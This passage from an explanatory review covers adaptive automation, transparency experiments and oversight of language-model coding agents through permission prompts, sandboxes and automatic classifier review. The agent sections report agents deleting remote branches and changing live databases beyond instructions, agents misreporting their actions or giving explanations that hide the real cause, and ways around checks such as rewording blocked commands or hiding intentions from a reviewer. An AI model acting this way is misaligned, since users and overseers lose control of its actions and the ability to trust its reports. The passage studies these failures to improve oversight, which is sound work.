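| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | Higher |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | Higher |
| Anticipation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | Unclear |

The aviators' workload ratings barely differ across conditions, and the lowest is for the visible panel with voluntary handoffs. The panel had no significant effect on these ratings or on those they gave every 30 seconds during the sessions. The claim that it raised workload therefore depends on other measures, chiefly multitasking efficiency and the warning lights, but the aviators did significantly better on both with the panel visible. The panel's largest effect in the study was this improvement in multitasking, 0.80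 against 0.63 on average, which Vogl and colleagues cite as evidence of harm.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers overlooked their own reversal of the signs. They trained a statistical classifier to tell visible-panel sessions from hidden-panel ones, and it gave multitasking a large positive weight. Hidden-panel sessions scored higher on the classifier, so the researchers concluded that multitasking was better in those sessions. With the signs reversed, the result means that multitasking was worse. The classifier's 96.9% accuracy shows that the two kinds of session differed, but not which was better.

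Their overall test of workload also can't show whether the panel raised or lowered it. The researchers reduced ten measures to seven components and reported a significant effect of the panel with 1 and 23 degrees of freedom (counts that depend on how many quantities and people a test involves). Those figures fit a test of one combined number per session. A joint test of seven components in 24 people would have 7 and 17. Each component's sign is arbitrary, so unless the researchers aligned the signs before combining the components, a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more workload.

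The table could be wrong, but swapped "visible" and "hidden" headings alone wouldn't explain the mismatch. Switching them back would make the multitasking and warning-light scores fit the conclusion, but the comprehension scores would then contradict it.

### What the aviators knew

To measure awareness, Vogl and colleagues froze the simulation at random moments and asked the aviators questions. One comprehension question asked which tasks the software had taken over during the previous round, which is close to the most important test of observability for adaptive automation. Comprehension was better with the panel hidden, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.70 when it was visible. The aviators also looked back at the joystick task less often when the panel was visible. As with the nuclear crews who had separate displays of their automation's progress, the extra panel may have drawn attention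 away from the work.

Who made the change mattered more, with comprehension averaging 0.84 when handoffs were voluntary and 0.64 when they were forced. This fits Wickens's point that people better remember actions they generate themselves. For example, an aviator who has just flipped the radio switch doesn't need a panel to show who controls the radio.

The anticipation scores are harder to use because the researchers treat a lower score as better in one analysis and a higher score as better in another. They state that higher awareness scores are always better, which would make the visible panel far better. But they also state that they scored numerical answers by percentage deviation from the truth, and their example of an anticipation question (how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt) is numerical. If the scores measure error, 0.72 is a bad result and the researchers' conclusion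 is right.

The average of 0.21 for the hidden panel with forced handoffs is also odd because its standard deviation is 0.41, which is what 24 people would produce if five scored 1 and 19 scored 0. The spread in the other three sessions is much smaller, so that session may have used a different kind of question or scoring. Until Vogl and colleagues clarify this, the anticipation scores shouldn't count for or against the panel. Even reliable answers about the next workload prompt wouldn't show whether an aviator expected the next handover.

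### Trust, glances and the radio

The finding about trust rests on one measure, the share of time the aviators spent looking at the fuel task while the software was running it. This averaged about 26% with forced handoffs and 13% with voluntary ones, and it was the only measure of trust that passed the researchers' correction for multiple tests. Ratings of trust and the share of time the aviators left tasks to the software didn't differ significantly between sessions. The panel also didn't make the aviators feel that they understood the system better.

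Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust. But an aviator whose fuel task has just been taken from her may look at it because she is surprised and wants to find out what has happened. The software also made mistakes, so some checking was sensible. The experiment didn't measure whether each handoff gave the task to the better performer, so it can't show whether either kind of handoff made reliance more appropriate.

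The radio scores are better evidence for voluntary handoffs. They averaged 69 when the aviators decided and 44 when the software did, which favors voluntary handoffs however the signs are read. The highest and lowest scores both came with the panel visible, the highest when the aviators decided and the lowest when the software did. This pattern suggests that seeing the workload score helps people who can act on it and distracts those who can't, but the test for such an interaction fell just short of significance.

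People who can choose how much control to keep don't always choose well. In a thesis on "task shedding", or handing tasks to automation, Lehman (2019) found that participants preferred to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable and they were running out of time. The transparency of the automation had no effect. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation To Individuals*, likewise warn engineers that the amount of control operators want may not match what they need. Preferences and feelings of trust are therefore weaker grounds for choosing voluntary handoffs than the comprehension and radio scores.

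### The panel did two jobs

A more basic problem is that the comparison between panels varied both what the aviators could see and what they could adjust. The visible panel also let them alter, "to an extent", how the software made its decisions, so hiding it removed that control along with the information.

Either seeing the workload score or setting the limits could explain the results. The aviators' multitasking may have improved because they could see a busy period coming, or because they set the limits to suit themselves and would have done just as well without the score. Their comprehension may have suffered because they were reading the panel or because they were changing its settings. The results don't include how often they used these controls or what they changed.

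Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that each feature had only two settings, that the sessions were too short to show how trust develops, and that a desktop simulator lacks the stress of real flight. They don't mention the double role of the panel or the mismatch with their table. Their experiment supports letting pilots decide on handoffs when there is time. It also suggests showing the trigger where it doesn't compete with the tasks, but gives designers no good reason to hide it.

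### Letting people choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues tested in 2025 whether operators who can see the software's reasons on request ask for them at the right moments. They used their task of choosing between two uncrewed vehicles, in which the software's advice was right 80% of the time. Participants saw either the sparse display, the full display with the software's calculations, or whichever of the two they chose for that mission. They could not change what the software was allowed to do.

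In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a full or sparse display. They chose the full display in 39% of missions, even though it caused no delay and added little clutter. They rated those missions as more difficult, at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they chose the sparse display. They asked for the full display about as often on high-risk missions as on low-risk ones, although a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

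| First experiment | Sparse display | Full display | Own choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Bias (negative means inclined to agree) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Choosing their own display didn't make the students better at telling right advice from wrong. As the table shows, they accepted more of the right advice than with the sparse display, but they were also more inclined to agree in general. They didn't reject significantly more or less of the wrong advice. They also reported more workload when they chose the display than when the software alternated between the two, perhaps because choosing took effort.

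The fixed full display didn't improve discrimination in this experiment either, so the choosers may have had nothing to gain. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, closer to their earlier ones, with 88 students. They removed the six-second preview, gave each display its own block of 50 missions, and in the choice block let students open the full display at any time with a click. Students opened it in 43% of missions. Again, they were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display, but their trust was higher than with the fixed sparse display.

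Part of the reason may be that many people treated the choice as a fixed setting. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened the full display and 12 opened it every time. The rest may have misjudged when they needed help. This is hard to check by comparing their scores with and without the full display, because they opened it for the harder missions, and the difficulty could have lowered their scores even if the display helped.

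The experiments also measured how people handle wrong advice less well than how they handle right advice, because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations per display, in 50 missions with advice that was right 80% of the time. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones, the full display did improve discrimination, decision time, workload and trust, but it still didn't help people reject wrong advice. Their one-line summary for practitioners, that greater transparency improves accuracy, is based on the pooled results and not on the two new experiments.

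Letting students choose their own display did not make them measurably less accurate than the fixed full display did, even though they opened the full one in fewer than half of the missions. Designers could therefore use an "explain" button to keep a crowded screen clearer, provided that anything the operator must know, such as which tasks the machine has just taken over, stays visible without a click.

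### A machine that chooses what to show

If people are poor judges of when they need an explanation, the machine could decide when to give one. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts its display accordingly. In this form of adaptive automation, the machine varies how much it explains, but the person always makes the decision.

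Their participants searched 15 buildings per mission, as fast as possible, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Half the buildings contained gunmen. Searching a building took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light armour, but anyone who met a gunman in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. At low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

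The system uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for making a series of decisions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. The model has four parts:

| Part | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the advice, and how long she takes to respond |
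| Reward | Seconds lost, counted as a negative number |

The actions can be combined in 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways, but the controller can choose only the level of transparency. Akash and colleagues collected data from 196 participants, who each completed one mission at each fixed level of transparency. They used these data to estimate how likely people were to move between low and high trust, and between low and high workload, after each combination.

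The controller then follows each new participant by updating its estimate after every response:

new estimate of a state ∝ (probability of the response in that state) × (probability of having moved into that state)

Suppose it puts the chance that trust is high at 80%, and the participant rejects the advice. In the fitted model, people with high trust reject advice 2.13% of the time and people with low trust reject it 99.71% of the time. The estimate becomes

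0.8 × 0.0213 / (0.8 × 0.0213 + 0.2 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.08

A single rejection therefore lowers the estimate from 80% to 8%. "Trust" in the model means little more than whether the person has just agreed with the robot, so almost nothing remains of Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A participant who rejects one recommendation because she can see a gunman in a thermal image counts as having lost trust, though she may think as highly of the robot as before.

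Workload in the model is also nearly the same as response time. The average response takes about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, so somebody who pauses to examine the images carefully will look overloaded.

### What the controller tries to achieve

The controller chooses the level of transparency that it expects to bring the highest total reward over the coming decisions, with later ones counting for less. The reward for each decision is

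R = ζ × (decision reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward)

The decision reward is −3 for light armour in a safe building, −7 for heavy armour anywhere and −23 for light armour with gunmen present. The response-time reward is minus the time the participant takes to decide. The weight ζ sets how much the decision reward matters compared with the response-time reward.

This is a better goal than maximising trust, because following the robot is often a mistake. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, whereas wearing heavy armour takes 7. Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore wear heavy armour every time. Light armour is worthwhile only when the chance of gunmen is below 20%, and she needs more evidence than the recommendation to know when that is the case.

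The thermal images supply such evidence. As with the vehicle displays that did calculations for people, high transparency may help here because it includes information about the task, rather than because it explains how the robot reached its recommendation.

Akash and colleagues tested three weights. At 0.50, the controller mostly used the medium display and never showed the images, because they slowed people down too much. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated that trust was very high, to make people check before they agreed.

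In two validation studies, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions, fixed high transparency produced the best decisions but the slowest responses. Each version of the controller fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and a higher weight brought it closer to fixed high transparency. With the weight at 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

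A designer can therefore use the weight to choose a compromise. Estimating trust may not have been necessary, though, because showing the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also give a result between the two extremes. To test whether the estimate matters, researchers could borrow the paired control from Bailey and colleagues' EEG experiment and show a second person the same sequence of displays as the first, regardless of how the second person behaves.

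Total mission time would also be informative, since participants were trying to minimise it. Both rewards are in seconds, so a weight of 0.50 amounts to minimising that total. Akash and colleagues compare the two parts separately, which shows the trade-off but not which arrangement finished the mission fastest.

The researchers acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other, although their model treats them as independent. They also note that the model was trained on data from people whose display stayed the same for a whole mission, whereas the controller sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next. Such changes could be confusing in themselves. On the warship, an operator whose machine stopped displaying its reasons might conclude that it had none, or that its sensors had failed. A system that adapts its explanations would need to indicate when some are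 hidden and let her call them up.

### Separating seeing from adjusting

Controlled comparisons matter in this field because uncontrolled studies tend to report more favorable results. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a searchable map of research findings, includes 103 claims about transparency and trust from uncontrolled observation, and 94 of them report that trust increased. Of 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight report an increase and six report no effect. One paper can contribute several claims, and the counts don't measure the size of any effect, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about evidence without a comparison group.

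To separate seeing from adjusting, a study would need at least four conditions:

| | Operator can't move the limits | Operator can move the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Panel hidden | Task switches only | Task switches, plus "help sooner" and "help later" buttons |
| Panel visible | Workload score and fixed limits | Workload score and movable limits |

The aviator experiment resembles a comparison of the top left cell with the bottom right. The other two cells would show what each feature does alone. The design includes buttons because people can adjust a limit without seeing it, as when they ask a colleague to step in a little earlier next time.

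Researchers would also have to separate the effect of controlling the automation's limits from the effect of the limits themselves. Participants who can adjust the limits may end up with better ones, and the benefit could come from those settings rather than from having control. One solution is to pair participants, so that one chooses the limits and the other is given the same settings. If the one who chooses does better, choosing must have helped in some way other than producing better limits, perhaps by making changes to them easier to predict.

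The rule for who has the final say over each handover should stay the same in all four cells. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a different rule, so that one group approves handovers and another can only veto them. Varying the rule and the limits at the same time would bring back the problem of the aviators' panel, because moving a limit means something different when the machine acts on it than when the machine only makes a suggestion.

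Researchers also need to score each handover on whether it gave the task to whichever was more likely to do it well at that moment, the operator or the software. In the aviator experiment, the researchers knew the software's performance in advance, so they would mainly have had to measure how well each aviator did each task alone in quiet and busy periods.

Trust ratings can't replace this score. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people received suggestions while exploring data. Transparency didn't significantly change their trust in the suggestions, yet they used more suggestions in the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate.

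The study would need more participants than the Army's. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between two displays when every participant used both. With 24 participants, the difference would have to be about 0.77 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Testing whether the panel helps more when people can move the limits usually takes an even larger sample, because it requires comparing two differences.

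The sessions should also last longer than ten minutes. Operators need time to learn what a new limit does, and some may set it during a busy spell and then forget it. A study that ends before the workload falls again would miss that mistake.

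## Language-model agents: visible plans and adjustable permissions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task one action at a time. An agent asked to fix a bug might read some files, edit two of them, run the tests and try again. Before each action, it either goes ahead or stops to consult the user. Stopping returns a decision to the user, which changes the division of work during the task, as happens when the warship's machine returns the northern sector. But a track count or workload score may not trigger this change, because the model's output can determine when the agent stops.

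The user still needs to see what the agent is doing and why, and to control what it may do without asking. Both are hard when one task can involve hundreds of actions, many of them commands she has never seen.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads, but may be unable to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only watch or use an emergency off switch.

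Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to ask permission before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance of agents at higher levels.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level fits this claim poorly. A tester runs the agent alone, then gradually adds human help until it passes a set of tasks. The least help it needs determines the level. An agent that never consults anyone and fails most tasks would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy rating. Counting how often the agent acts without approval would measure autonomy more directly.

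A single level can also hide differences between actions. Programming agents often let the user approve network access while they edit files without asking.

### From approval prompts to automatic review

The two best-documented examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write and run software on a user's computer.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops to ask for the user's consent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's example, the prompt describes the action as "Run the test suite" and shows the actual command underneath. The user can approve the action once, approve it and stop further questions about similar commands, or refuse it. She can also add a comment to a refusal to tell the agent what to do instead.

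To avoid answering the same question repeatedly, a user can write rules that allow an action, block it or always require a prompt. Blocking rules take priority, followed by prompting rules and then allowing rules, even when the allowing rule is more specific. This fixed order settles in advance conflicts that a warship's crew would have to resolve for itself, but it also prevents the user from making an exception to a broad ban.

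These rules define a permitted range, many of them by matching the text of a command. A rule against "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't match the same command written as "git -C . push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. The rule has the same weakness as a working agreement that depends on the machine's own labels, because the agent writes the text that the rule checks.

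OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on its Codex agent. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can access, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder but has no network access, and it asks before exceeding those limits. On the user's computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so rewording a command doesn't get around it. For its own staff, OpenAI allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

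Permissions help only if something other than the agent enforces them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* records agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction and attempting unintended changes to a live database. An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker than a rule. Claude Code's automatic reviewer rereads the conversation and treats the instruction as a reason to block an action, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and the user may not realise it has gone.

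Users can also review an agent's plan before work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, but it normally can't edit the project until the user approves the proposal, which she can first change in a text editor. As with a play, she authorises many steps at once, but the agent writes the plan for the specific job, so nobody has to foresee that job.

When the user approves the plan, she also sets the agent's permissions by choosing whether it should continue automatically or ask about each edit. In automatic mode, the agent can edit most files in the project without asking, including files that aren't in the plan. A user who chooses this mode thinking she has approved only the listed changes has allowed other edits too.

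In automatic mode, a second model, the classifier, replaces the user as the reviewer of riskier actions. The process runs as follows:

1. The program applies the user's rules, apart from some very broad permissions that it suspends.
2. It lets most read-only actions and edits inside the project go ahead.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try a safer approach.
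5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program starts asking the user again.

The last step is adaptive automation in the strict sense, because the machine hands approval back to a person when a count reaches a limit. Users can't change either limit. Most interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in automatic mode, though users can switch it off at any time.

| Control | If the user does nothing | Equivalent in adaptive automation |
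|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The action waits | Consent |
| Allowing or blocking rule | The rule decides | Permitted range |
| Plan review | Editing doesn't start | Consent to a whole job |
| Classifier | The action runs unless the classifier blocks it | Another machine gives or refuses consent |
| Interrupting the agent | The agent carries on | Veto without a countdown |

### How experience changes oversight

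Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use these controls. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

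Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if users were no more watchful, because users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And those who reach 750 sessions kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

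Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. The study didn't assess whether people interrupted at the right moments, so it can't show whether they came to rely on the agent more appropriately.

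The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic calls such stops an important kind of oversight. However, Anthropic's later automatic mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Users who switch to this mode to avoid permission prompts may therefore also lose questions they would have wanted.

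### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people approve prompts carelessly, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

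The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both would have blocked only 943.

This is good evidence that a long series of prompts is a poor safeguard. It is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's advantage came from sensitivity and how much from a greater readiness to refuse.

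An earlier test did measure both kinds of error. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use at Anthropic and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

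When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most blocks wrong. If ten out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. Users who review the blocked actions might then learn to approve them without checking, as they did with the original prompts.

Some of the evidence for automatic review is weaker. Among sessions that safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in people and tasks could explain the gap. Business customers who adopted automatic mode reportedly produce about 25% more sets of code changes, but they also chose the mode, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra code. Anthropic also reports that none of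 the planted instructions in an outside test took control of its latest models in automatic mode. But they succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

OpenAI has a similar system, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. A reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. The main agent finds another way forward in four of those seven cases and asks the user in the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

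In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and rejected 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Users had approved all of the real requests, but Trębacz and colleagues list tired human reviewers among their reasons for building the system, so the first figure measures convenience better than safety. They also found that many people had written rules allowing every command beginning with "python", which gives an agent almost unlimited freedom. People may adjust permissions mainly to stop the agent from asking for approval.

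### Shared plans and long logs

Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI lets people plan with an agent that browses the web. The user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that are hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a qualitative study in which participants liked the security of approvals, but three complained that the agent acted without incorporating their changes to the plan.

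*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same sessions. Twelve employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. The results were wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer.

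The information was often there, but it was in a long record of steps, summaries and screenshots. The researchers therefore tested three shorter displays with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written answer linked to evidence. The third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked answer and 15 of 23 with the list.

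This ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a process look reasonable even when one of its steps is wrong. The list of assumptions covers small choices the agent made without asking, so the user can correct them afterwards instead of answering a question about each one.

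The researchers then built an improved version based on the list and tested it with another group of 12. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are imprecise with so few people, but the increased confidence is a concern because a display should make people less sure of wrong answers.

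Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. This shows that they engage with plans more than with single prompts, but these studies are a reason not to assume that they reject the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

### When the stated reason isn't the cause

A language model has no explicit switching rule that designers could use to generate an accurate reason. It produces its own explanation, which may not describe what led to the action. This applies whether the agent is explaining why it is asking for help or what it did. Anthropic's list of reasons for Claude's stops has a related weakness, because Claude inferred them from the records. They describe what the stops looked like, which may not be what caused them.

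An agent can also be wrong about what it has done. In the pizza task, its log recorded three items added to the order, but the browser showed two, and the user believed the log. A user can easily catch that kind of mistake by looking at the order. A false account of why the agent acted is harder to catch, because there may be nothing on the screen to compare it with.

Testers can look for such false accounts with the same replay check they use for a takeover message. Because a model may respond differently each time, they need many runs with and without the stated condition. Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and explains that the branch contains unfinished work. If it asks in 90 of 100 runs with the unfinished work and 88 of 100 without it, the unfinished work made almost no difference to whether it asked.

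They could also add an influence to see whether the agent mentions it. For example, they might leave a note in the project in which a senior colleague calls the branch safe to delete. If the agent then stops asking but says it decided by inspecting the code, its explanation leaves out the real cause, which was the note, and a user who reads it would wrongly think the agent had checked the branch.

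Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanation of why an action is safe, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on the cases of overreach. The extra length may have contributed, so the test doesn't prove that the explanations misled the classifier. If they did, it made the same mistake as Microsoft's participants, who accepted a wrong answer because the steps sounded sensible.

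People still need to know what the agent is doing, and a program can tell them part of it without relying on the model. Before certain commands that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the Claude Code program checks for such changes and passes the result to the classifier. A prompt could show the user the same result, such as "this will erase changes to three files", above the agent's description. The user could then judge the command by its effect, even if the agent's reason for it was wrong.

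Checks on actions also have gaps. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees it. Both companies suggest that monitoring the model's written reasoning could catch problems that checks on actions miss. This works only when the reasoning reveals the model's intentions, so monitoring can supplement enforced limits on an agent's actions but not replace them.
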